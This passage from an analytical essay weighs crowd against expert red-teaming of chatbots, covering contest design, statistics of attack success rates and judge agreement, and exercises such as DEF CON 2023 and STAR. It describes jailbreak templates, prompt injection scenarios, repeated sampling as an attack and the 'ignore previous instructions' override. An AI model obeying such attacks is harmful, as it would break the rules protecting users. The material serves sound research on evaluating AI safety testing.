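| People assigned | 245 | 244 |
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 19 |
| Median score | 13 | 11 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 100 |

Sharing led to a better winning solution, although secrecy led to more effort and more variety. When people shared their work, they studied the leading solutions and improved on them, so they converged on a few promising approaches. Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation, concludes that sharing is probably more useful when an effective solution already exists, and secrecy when none does.

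Whether red-teaming entrants should see each other's work depends on what the organiser wants to learn. An organiser who wants to know how badly the strongest attack could break a model should probably let entrants build on each other's work. Secrecy may be better for coverage, which requires many different attacks, even if none is especially impressive. A working attack that everyone can see might also reach people who want to use it.

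I wouldn't lean too heavily on one experiment, and neither do its authors.

Boudreau and Lakhani tested each rule only once, but the mixed group fell between the other two on all the main measures, which makes a chance result less likely. They caution that the higher top score under sharing may not carry over to other settings. The greater variety under secrecy came partly from extra work: the secretive group tried about one new approach for every 12 submissions, compared with about one for every 5 in the sharing group.

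Benkler also reviews research showing that payment can weaken people's non-financial reasons for doing something, an effect known as crowding out. A reward can reduce a group's total motivation, or replace people who care about the project with people who care about the reward. Weblogs Inc., for example, tried to improve on peer production by paying top contributors, and failed. Open-source software is the main exception, since paid and unpaid programmers often work on the same project. Benkler argues that this can work when the people who pay don't also govern the project.

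Prize arenas don't meet that condition, because the organisers and sponsors provide the money and set the goals. This may not matter much for entrants who came for the contest, but it could for the volunteers. One interviewee in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* guessed that only about a dozen people on Twitter were really active. If several of them moved to prize scenarios, they would have less time to explore odd model behaviour that no contest pays for. This is speculative, because the evidence on crowding out comes from other kinds of work, and prizes also bring status, which some of the volunteers wanted anyway.

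### Two meanings of "creative"

The premise that inventing attacks is creative work runs together two different things. One is how inventive the search has to be. The other is how easy it is to measure the result. They often go together in art: a novelist has to invent a great deal, and readers disagree about whether the novel is any good. In red-teaming they can come apart, which gives four combinations:

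| | People can check the result against a stated rule | Reasonable judges may disagree about the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine search | A known trick against a stated rule | A routine probe for a culturally contested stereotype |
| Inventive search | A new trick against a stated rule | A harm nobody has named |

Many attacks in the 2025 Gray Swan contest used a known trick to try to break a stated rule. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one template into which an attacker could put almost any forbidden request. Without further changes, it worked for 33 to 58 percent of the tested goals on five models. Using the template takes little imagination, and the contest's criteria determine whether it worked.

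In one scenario from the same contest, a shopping assistant knows that its user is 14 and must not buy a gun for him. An entrant might spend days devising a way to break this rule that nobody has tried, but anyone with the record of the assistant's actions can see whether it placed the order. The check was even simpler in the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where a computer tested whether the agent had completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Attacks like these are inventive, but they fit Benkler's description of functional work because anyone can test whether they work.

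A Korean exercise from 2026 illustrates how a routine probe for a contested stereotype can produce replies that are hard to judge. According to Feffer and colleagues, the organisers asked people with experience of stereotypes about *jibangdae*, universities outside the Seoul area, to find harmful replies about these universities. The participants received cards suggesting strategies, so they didn't have to invent much, but they had no definition of harm and few guidelines for judging the replies. A participant could easily get a chatbot to say, for example, that *jibangdae* graduates often struggle to get jobs at large companies. But participants might disagree about whether this reply is a violation, since one might call it a stereotype and another might call it an accurate description of employers' prejudice.

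It is hard to give an example of a harm nobody has named, because describing the harm names it. Suppose the meal planner gradually steers a user who wants to lose weight towards smaller and smaller dinners over three months. Each menu respects her allergies and looks reasonable by itself. A tester would have to notice the pattern and then persuade other people that it was a fault.

The volunteers in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* similarly drew two distinctions about harm that the researchers had not seen in earlier lists: whether the user was trying to get a harmful result, and whether that result affected the user or someone else. One interviewee thought that a rude reply on a private screen hardly mattered, but that a bot people could trick into insulting strangers on social media did matter.

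A fault can also move from one part of the grid to another, because someone has to do open-ended work on it before anyone can write a rule for it. In the winter of 2022–23, volunteers were still trying to explain to developers that prompt injection existed and made some products unsafe to build. By March 2025, organisers could write dozens of prompt injection scenarios with criteria for success.

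### A revised prediction

If this is right, crowds should struggle most where judgement is contested, rather than where attacks have to be new. When the rule for judging submissions is clear, an organiser can easily reject bad ones, so it doesn't matter much if most entrants are unskilled. One entrant in a thousand may find a new attack, and the other 999 only add to the organiser's computing bill. If the rule is unclear, more entrants may just produce more disagreement.

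Inventiveness should still matter, mainly because it widens the range of faults a crowd finds. A crowd that keeps reusing familiar tricks will miss faults that only a new trick would reveal, though the violations of a clear rule that it does report can still be valid.

The prediction implies that a crowd's findings about contested harms should be less reliable than its findings about clear ones. If the crowd's new attacks on clearly stated rules turned out to be just as unreliable as its reports of stereotypes, the prediction would be wrong. It doesn't imply that experts would do better on contested questions. Three specialists from similar backgrounds might agree about the Korean chatbot's reply because they share the same blind spot. People who attended a regional university may be better judges, and an open call might reach more of them than a company would through its usual contacts.

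The claim is harder to apply to red-teaming because some results are easier to check than others, even in a contest with written criteria. A passage of supposedly dangerous advice takes more interpretation than a record of a purchase. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, an AI system judged the submissions first, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the UK and US government institutes. When the organisers later turned the attacks into a benchmark, they screened them with a stricter AI judge, which suggests that they didn't fully trust the original verdicts.

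Defining the harm for red-teamers may also make them worse at finding successful attacks. Feffer and colleagues tested this with an AI model in place of human attackers. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to produce 45 versions, and the model used each version to attack five models, including a copy of itself, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another AI model judged the results. Attacks succeeded 15.1 percent of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 percent when they didn't. They succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't.

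This evidence is only suggestive. Just two of the five original sets of instructions contained definitions, so something else about those two may explain the difference, and people may not respond to instructions as an AI model does. But a trade-off is plausible, because a definition makes a violation easier to judge and may also discourage testers from looking elsewhere. Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions largely decides what an exercise covers. A lack of reports about a problem is therefore not reassuring if testers were never asked to look for it.

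### In defence of the original argument

The best reply on behalf of the original argument accepts that most crowd tests aren't peer production. In his 2017 essay, Benkler writes that crowdsourcing of the Mechanical Turk kind is "incapable of producing innovation" because it uses simple labour on well-defined tasks. In his view, creative and complex problems require social motives as well as pay. Crowd tests mostly lack the features that make peer production good at exploring: participants don't choose the goal, they often work alone, and many of them work for money. So we should still expect crowd tests to be bad at inventing attacks, though for a different reason from the one the original argument gave.

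The claim is persuasive for crowdworkers who receive a flat fee. They have little reason to spend a week on an idea that will probably fail when a familiar trick earns the same amount in ten minutes. The claim is much less persuasive for prize competitions. Benkler himself says they can find exceptional solutions when nobody knows in advance which approach will work, because the sponsor can let many people try and pay only for success. A red team often needs such a solution, since a single good attack is enough to show that a fault exists.

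Benkler adds that a prize competition still needs a fairly explicit definition of success. The defence is strong on this point. An entrant who noticed that the meal planner's dinners were shrinking would have no category to submit the finding under, and would earn nothing for the hours spent on it. If "inventing attacks" includes inventing the standard for judging them, prize contests should be weak at it, and the original and revised predictions agree.

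The imitation is not clear evidence that crowds invent little, though a defender of the claim could cite it as such. In *Don't Listen To Me*, the imitators were in the "expert" groups, so copying may be how most people attack models, however an organiser recruits them. In the 2025 arena, there were clusters of copies, but most of the successful attacks were closely tailored to one goal and one model. Such tailoring takes more than pasting in somebody else's prompt, though it isn't the same as inventing a new method.

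The two predictions differ most clearly for prize contests that call for new attacks but have clear rules. The original argument implies that crowds should do badly in these contests, while the revised argument implies that they should do well. Gray Swan's contests on indirect prompt injection largely fit this description.

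## What it means for a red-team finding to be reliable

A researcher has to decide what counts as a reliable result before testing whether crowds are good at inventing attacks on clearly stated rules. "Reliable" can refer to at least four properties, and an exercise can have some of them without the others.

| Property | Question | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | Does the same prompt produce the violation again? | Share of reruns that produce it |
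| Agreement | Do separate judges call the same replies violations? | Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Coverage | How many of the model's faults did the testers find? | Faults found, divided by an estimate of the total |
| Validity | Does the count measure the intended harm? | No single number, but several checks |

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers question whether red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results, because the outcome can change with the team's make-up, instructions and tools, and with the number of rounds. They add that a team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already raised the doubt about reproducibility.

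These doubts are mostly about whole exercises. A single finding can be solid even if no second team would have come across it.

### Existence and frequency

If the meal planner recommends peanut sauce to an allergic user, and does so again when someone else runs the same conversation, the fault exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticisms. It hardly matters whether a toxicologist or a teenager found the fault, because anyone with access to the same system can check it.

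The strength of the proof depends on how often the check confirms a fault that isn't there. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds of a hypothesis. If the check has a false-positive probability of ε, a confirmed finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by about 1/ε. If the check confirms one in 50 false reports, a confirmed finding raises the odds about fiftyfold.

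A claim about how common the fault is needs much more than one case. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts in which exactly one draws a harmful reply. That reply is enough to show that the model can produce harmful replies, but the full result is also evidence that they are fairly rare. A model with a 1 percent harm rate would be expected to produce about five harmful replies in this test, so seeing only one favours a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by nearly 7 to 1.

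### Repeatability

The obvious measure of repeatability is the share of reruns in which the violation recurs. If the meal planner makes the same mistake in 6 of 20 reruns, the estimate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 54 percent. Twenty reruns are enough to show that the mistake wasn't a fluke, but they give only a rough idea of the rate. A developer shouldn't close a report after only a few safe reruns, because with a true rate of 30 percent, three reruns would all come out safe about a third of the time.

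Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured repeatability on a larger scale by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. An AI judge marked each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one kind of verdict over the 20 runs. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the overall verdict 92.5 percent of the time.

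A test that runs every prompt once will get most of them right and a noticeable minority wrong. The errors were concentrated in particular topics. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same verdict. By this definition, 89 percent of requests involving copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models respond less consistently where the boundary of harm is unclear. If so, findings about contested harms are harder to reproduce as well as harder to judge, which fits the prediction that crowds will struggle most with these harms.

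However, the judge may also have been inconsistent. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all the randomness from the model's replies, 5 to 12 percent of requests got mixed verdicts, and for one model Larsen traced at least 9 of 81 such cases to the judge alone. The percentages also may not apply to a contest, because the requests used no jailbreaks and the models were much smaller than the ones most people use.

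It is better to run each prompt several times at the temperature customers get than to lower the temperature to make findings more repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it unless the low setting is the one under study, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

How often a fault must recur to matter depends on whether people meet it by accident or try to trigger it. A customer asking for a dinner menu sees one reply, so a mistake that appears once in a thousand runs will harm few customers. Someone trying to extract a password can resend the same prompt until it works, so a fault that rare can still matter.

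### Agreement between judges

Rerunning a prompt doesn't help if people can't agree on whether the reply is a violation. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of replies on which two judges give the same verdict. This tends to be high when violations are rare, because both judges call most replies safe, and it would be 100 percent if they called every reply safe without reading any.

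Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed proportion of agreement and Pe is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For an example, take two judges who read the same 100 replies from the meal planner:

| | Judge B: violation | Judge B: safe |
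| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A: violation | 5 | 5 |
| Judge A: safe | 5 | 85 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 replies, so their observed agreement (Po) is 0.90. Each rater calls 10 percent of the replies violations. By chance, they would both say "violation" 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "safe" 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so their expected agreement (Pe) is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, well below the observed agreement.

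These numbers come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), a study of agreement measures in general. In another of its cases, the judges agree that 90 replies are safe, and each flags a different five of the remaining ten. Agreement is still 90 percent, but kappa falls to −0.05. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different index, the B-statistic, which is about 0.9 in both cases.

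For red-teaming, I think kappa gives the more useful warning, because the judges are there to find violations and in the second case they didn't agree on a single one. A simple addition is to report separately how many of the "violation" verdicts the other judge matched, which is 10 out of 20 in the first case and none out of 10 in the second.

Kappa also depends on the share of replies that are violations. Suppose two judges each classify 95 percent of violations and 95 percent of safe replies correctly, and make their mistakes independently. If half the replies are violations, their kappa will be about 0.81. If only 5 percent are violations, it will be about 0.45, even though the judges are equally accurate in both cases. Contest judges mostly see submissions that an entrant already believes to be successful, whereas a researcher who marks every attempt mostly sees failures. We would therefore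 learn little about which judges were better by comparing kappas from these two settings.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Because it works with more than two judges and with missing verdicts, it is convenient for crowd tests, in which fifty people may share the judging and each reply may get only three verdicts.

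Modest disagreement between judges can change a study's main result. In Larsen's study, two AI judges agreed on 89.1 percent of the replies that both marked, with a kappa of 0.62. Switching from one judge to the other lowered the share of requests with mixed verdicts for Llama 3.1 8B from 32 to 27.3 percent.

### Estimating a rate from a crowd's attempts

Suppose 100 testers make 20 attempts each to get an unsafe meal suggestion, and the judges confirm 120 violations. The attack success rate is 120 out of 2,000, or 6 percent. Miller gives the usual formula for its standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance from one sample to the next:

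standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.06 and n = 2,000, the standard error is about 0.53 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 5.0 to 7.0 percent.

This interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the attempts as 2,000 independent draws. One person's 20 attempts tend to resemble each other. A tester who has found a good trick will succeed repeatedly, and one who hasn't may fail every time. Kaur recommends the standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

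design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per tester, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts by the same tester. It is 0 when the result of one attempt gives no information about that tester's other attempts, and 1 when all of a tester's attempts turn out the same way. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 2,000 attempts carry about as much information as 417 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 4.8, to about 1.16 points, and the interval widens to about 3.7 to 8.3 percent.

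The correlation of 0.2 is invented, but an organiser who records who made each attempt can estimate the real one, which could easily be higher. At the extreme, six testers might have succeeded on all 20 of their attempts while the other 94 never succeeded. The total would still be 120 violations, but ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 100. In ordinary benchmarks, where the clusters are groups of related questions, Miller found that correcting for clustering could more than triple the standard error.

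The correction matters even more for experts, because there are usually fewer of them. If ten experts made 200 attempts each, with the same success rate and correlation, the design effect would be 40.8 and their 2,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 49 independent ones. The interval would run from zero to more than 12 percent. Even that interval would probably be too narrow, since *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, notes that standard corrections for clustering tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. A large crowd therefore has an advantage over a small panel for estimating a rate, however skilled the panel is. The crowd loses some of this advantage if its members copy prompts from the same forum, because attempts by different testers are then correlated too.

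Kaur is stricter about testers who adapt. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different person, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. By this standard, the crowd in the example ran at most 100 trials.

Published results often leave out details readers need to make these corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's document on its Claude 2 model, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes draw a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

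Even a correctly calculated interval describes only the attempts these testers chose to make, which differ from ordinary use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for this by weighting each task according to how much more or less common it is in real use than in the test. The organiser has to know that ratio, but usually doesn't in an open contest, because the entrants decide what to try. The organiser would do better to draw a random sample of real conversations.

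### Coverage and the faults that nobody found

Coverage is harder to measure because nobody knows how many faults a model has. *STADS* (2018), a framework for software testing, borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest without seeing all of them. The tester estimates the total number of faults and divides the number found by that estimate.

With two groups of testers, the simplest method is capture-recapture. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the basic formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, and notes that researchers have used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs:

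N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose a crowd finds 60 distinct faults in the meal planner, experts find 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The crowd found 24 of the experts' 40, or 60 percent. If the faults the experts found are a fair sample of all the faults, then the crowd's 60 faults are 60 percent of the total, so the total is 100, as the formula also gives (60 × 40 / 24). Together the groups found 76 different faults (60 + 40 − 24), so an estimated 24 remain unfound.

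The estimate relies on strong assumptions. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four: the population doesn't change between samples, nobody loses or misreads the marks, the samples are independent, and every member is equally likely to turn up. A red-team exercise could break all of them. The developer may fix faults during the test, two reports of one fault may seem to describe different faults, and testers may read each other's posts.

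The assumption of equal chances is the least realistic, since some faults are much easier to find than others. Suppose the meal planner really has 200 faults, of which 40 are easy and 160 are hard:

| | Faults in the system | Crowd finds | Experts find | Both find, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 40 | 36 (90%) | 24 (60%) | 21.6 |
| Hard | 160 | 24 (15%) | 16 (10%) | 2.4 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

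The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100. But the true number is 200, so 124 faults remain unfound instead of 24. The groups overlap so much because both are good at finding the easy faults, but under the formula, a large overlap implies that few faults are left to find.

Copying between the groups has the same effect. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, explains that capture-recapture underestimates the total when a case in one source is more likely to appear in another, and it recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can check for this. The estimate can also be far too high if the experts look only for medical errors and the crowd only for stereotypes, because the two groups may then share almost no findings.

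Crowds and experts probably both favour easy faults, so it seems safest to treat a capture-recapture estimate as a rough minimum unless the groups were clearly looking for different things. Organisers could also split a crowd at random into two halves and compare their lists. The overlap would show how many of the same faults a second crowd of the same kind would have found, though the bias towards easy faults would remain.

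Another approach estimates the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, without estimating how many kinds exist. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If testers have run 2,000 sessions and ten types have appeared just once, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 0.5 percent. The usual margins of error hold only if the tester sets the number of sessions in advance. Li and colleagues devised a version that lets a developer check after every session and stop when the risk looks low enough.

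Researchers used about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they identified 538 types of failure, to test a method for limiting the chance that the next session reveals a new type. When every verdict was correct, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10 percent. When an AI judge did most of the marking and people checked a sample, people had to mark only 896 sessions, but the test needed 8,943 sessions in total. Even a loose guarantee can therefore take thousands of sessions when a system fails in many rare ways. The method also weights each failure by how often users would encounter it, so a catastrophic fault that occurs once in a million sessions barely affects the result.

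### When nobody finds a violation

Suppose testers make 300 attempts at a forbidden goal and all of them fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts puts the limit at 0.57 percent, and that ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes almost 3,000 prompts.

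Clustering weakens this result too. If 15 people made the 300 attempts, 20 each, with the same correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 62 independent attempts and the limit would be nearer 5 percent. (Kaur treats this kind of substitution as an approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.)

The limit applies only to attempts of the same kind. If the 300 attempts were all single messages in English, it doesn't cover long conversations or messages in Javanese. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The benchmark prompts might still resemble what attackers send, since the real requests came from ordinary use.

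A clean result also means little unless the testers would have found the fault if it were there. Kaur suggests a positive control, in which the same testers or methods attack a model known to have the fault. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against unsafe models and 10 percent of the time against models whose risk is acceptable. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds 85 percent of the time against acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. The success rate against unsafe models is 90 percent in both cases, so readers also need the rate against acceptable models to interpret a failure. Kaur writes that developers often build such reference models but almost never report the results.

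### When attack success rates can be compared

Larger samples don't guarantee that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. Researchers often compare these rates to show that one model is safer than another, or that one method of attack is stronger. Each rate estimates some underlying quantity, such as the chance that a given kind of attack achieves a goal drawn from a given set. Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, argue that a comparison makes sense if the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the rates measure those quantities accurately, which they call measurement validity.

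Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of coherence with a well-known study that compared two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89 percent for the first and 31 percent for the second. The researchers sampled 392 responses to each forbidden request with the first method and selected the most promising one for judging, but sampled only one response with the second. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to testing a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year survival rate. The first method may be better, but these figures don't show that it is.

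Repeating the same request can be a very effective attack. In one experiment, a small Llama 2 model received each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, at a high temperature. At least one of the 50 responses succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model scored 88 percent, though with a different judge.

Measurement validity can fail when the requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in one published set and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Another supposedly harmful request in the set asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it helpfully raises its attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

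It can also fail because of the judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations it catches, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies it wrongly flags. In one example, two systems have the same true violation rate of 50 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, yet the reported rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between the systems. Switching between real judges can even reverse a ranking. In one study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 percent.

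When violations are rare, false positives can outnumber the real violations that judges catch. If the meal planner's judges catch 90 percent of real violations and wrongly flag 5 percent of safe replies, the crowd's reported rate of 6 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 1.2 percent. That is well below the lower end of the corrected confidence interval, which accounts for chance but not for biased judging.

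Chouldechova and colleagues chose their examples to make a point, so the examples show that comparisons can mislead badly, but not how often this happens. Their idea of validity also covers only whether a reply breaks the rule. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises typically end when harmful content appears. They rarely check whether someone could use it or could have done as well with a web search. An accurate count of rule-breaking answers may therefore still be a poor measure of danger.

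### Applying the conditions to crowds and experts

To compare a crowd with experts, a researcher has to begin by choosing a quantity that means the same thing for both groups. The common choices answer different questions:

| What the researcher counts | Question it answers | Possible distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of attempts that succeed | How often does one attempt from this group work? | Penalises testers who use many attempts to explore |
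| Share of testers who succeed within an hour | How likely is one member of the group to get through? | Depends heavily on whom the organiser recruited |
| Share of goals that anyone in the group achieves | Can the group as a whole break each rule? | Favours the larger group |
| Distinct faults per hour of work | Which group finds more for the same effort? | Depends on how the organiser merges duplicates |

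A study could find both that experts succeeded more often per attempt and that the crowd achieved more of the goals. Neither result is enough to decide which group to hire. The most useful measure for that decision is probably faults found per hour or per dollar, as long as the researcher also reports how serious the faults are.

The two groups then need the same version of the system, with the same safeguards, goals and criteria for success. This requirement can rule out comparing results from Gray Swan's public and private arenas.

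The judges shouldn't know which group made an attempt, but even then their errors can favor one group if the groups' attacks produce different kinds of reply. Suppose both groups actually succeed on 10 percent of attempts, and the judges catch 90 percent of the violations in each. Experts' attacks might draw out more technical replies, which look alarming even when they are harmless, so the judges wrongly flag 8 percent of the experts' safe replies and only 2 percent of the crowd's. The reported success rates would be 16.2 percent for the experts and 10.8 percent for the crowd, making the experts look 50 percent more successful when the two groups did equally well. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack, and the same reasoning applies to each group of testers. To do this, someone with the relevant knowledge would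 need to re-mark a random sample of both groups' replies, including ones the judges had called safe.

A researcher could also borrow Kaur's positive control and plant, say, twenty known faults in a test version of the meal planner. Counting how many each group finds would measure coverage without capture-recapture, though only for the kinds of fault the researcher thought to plant.

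## Crowd tests against stated harm categories

A crowd should be most dependable when the organiser defines failure in advance, because testers know what to look for and a judge can compare each submission with a written rule. Since 2023, organisers have run several large exercises like this and collected thousands of violations. They have published much less about whether those violations recur, whether judges agree about them, and how many faults the testers missed.

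| Exercise | Testers | What the organiser specified | Published evidence on reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 people at a hacking conference | 21 challenges | How often judges accepted a submission |
| STAR, January 2024 | 225 paid testers | A rule to break, plus other settings | Agreement between judges, spread of topics |
| NIST pilot, autumn 2024 | 457 people enrolled | Three scenarios | None in the organisers' paper |
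| CAMLIS, October 2024 | Top scorers from the NIST pilot | Six risk categories | None in the organisers' paper |
| Singapore, late 2024 | 54 invited specialists and 308 online participants | Five kinds of bias | How often judges accepted a submission |
| Singapore, January 2026 | More than 80 invited testers | Hidden text to extract | Success rate per attempt |

### The 2023 DEF CON challenge

Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and AI Village ran the first large public test at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. In Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers list eight developers whose models took part, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Most testers were conference visitors, but the organisers had also expected 120 community college students, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON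 31*. Crouse's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) reports that each person had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model and that independent judges marked the submissions.

The organisers wrote a goal for each of the 21 challenges and left participants to work out how to achieve it. In one example from the slides in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the participant had to persuade it to add them to the administrators' group without using prompt injection. In another, the participant had to get the model to falsely claim a qualification, such as a therapist's licence.

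OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' transparency report, which counts more than 17,000 conversations. Participants sent in 2,702 submissions, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. The share that judges accepted varied widely:

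| Goal | Submissions accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geographic information | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise a majority | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for a human rights violation | 20% |

These percentages are success rates among submitted conversations, not among all attempts. Participants submitted roughly one conversation in six, presumably the ones they thought had worked, so most failures were never counted. The 76 percent for mathematics therefore doesn't mean that the chatbots got about three-quarters of math problems wrong. Gray Swan (2025) did count every attempt in its contest that spring, and reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3 percent.

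The DEF CON percentages are closer to a measure of agreement, since they record how often a judge agreed with a participant that an attack had succeeded. Read this way, they fit the prediction that crowds struggle most with contested harms. People can easily check a sum, but may disagree about whether a chatbot excused forced labour or only described other people's excuses for it. However, developers had probably also trained their models harder against excusing forced labour than against bad arithmetic, so participants, who had only 50 minutes, may have submitted weak cases. The acceptance rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

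Participants tried the familiar trick of telling the model to ignore its previous instructions 580 times, and ITPro Today reports that every attempt failed. If the attempts were independent, the success rate was probably below about 0.5 percent, though one of the eight models could have had a higher rate. Questions containing a false assumption worked much better. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot went along with the claim.

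A customer could easily do the same by accident. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the transparency report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. The crowd produced evidence for this useful finding without anyone having to agree on what counts as offensive.

Another weakness of the comparison between categories is that, as OODA Loop records, the published conversations don't identify the vendor and the systems weren't equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection. An average over all of them doesn't describe any system that a customer could use. People from Google and Cohere, two of the companies that supplied models, also helped write the report, although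 it states that the analysis was done independently.

Sorelle Friedler and colleagues drew on the event in a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023). They argued that red-teaming can't hold companies to account by itself and needs to be combined with outside audits, impact assessments and public consultation. For example, judges accepted 45 percent of the submissions about false legal information, but a regulator can't learn from that figure how many tenants or defendants rely on such answers, or what happens to them when they do.

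Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* quotes a later, stronger criticism from DEF CON's own first "Hackers' Almanack", which argues that public red-teaming of an AI model isn't possible because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented and inadequate. This seems too strong for the DEF CON challenge, where the organisers wrote their own goals. If a hidden card number appears on the screen, it has leaked, regardless of the developer's documentation. But the criticism is persuasive for overcorrection, because a judge can't tell whether a model was too cautious without knowing how cautious it was meant to be.

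### STAR and the effect of detailed instructions

A few months later, Google researchers tried a much more structured approach in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 313 people in the United States, of whom 225 attacked a proprietary chatbot and 286 judged at least one conversation. They paid people for their time, at or above a living wage, so that nobody had a reason to rush. The testers produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each.

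Software wrote a separate set of instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with random values. It could set up to five things:

- the rule to break, such as a ban on promoting hatred
- how hard to push, from low to high
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information or seeking entertainment
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
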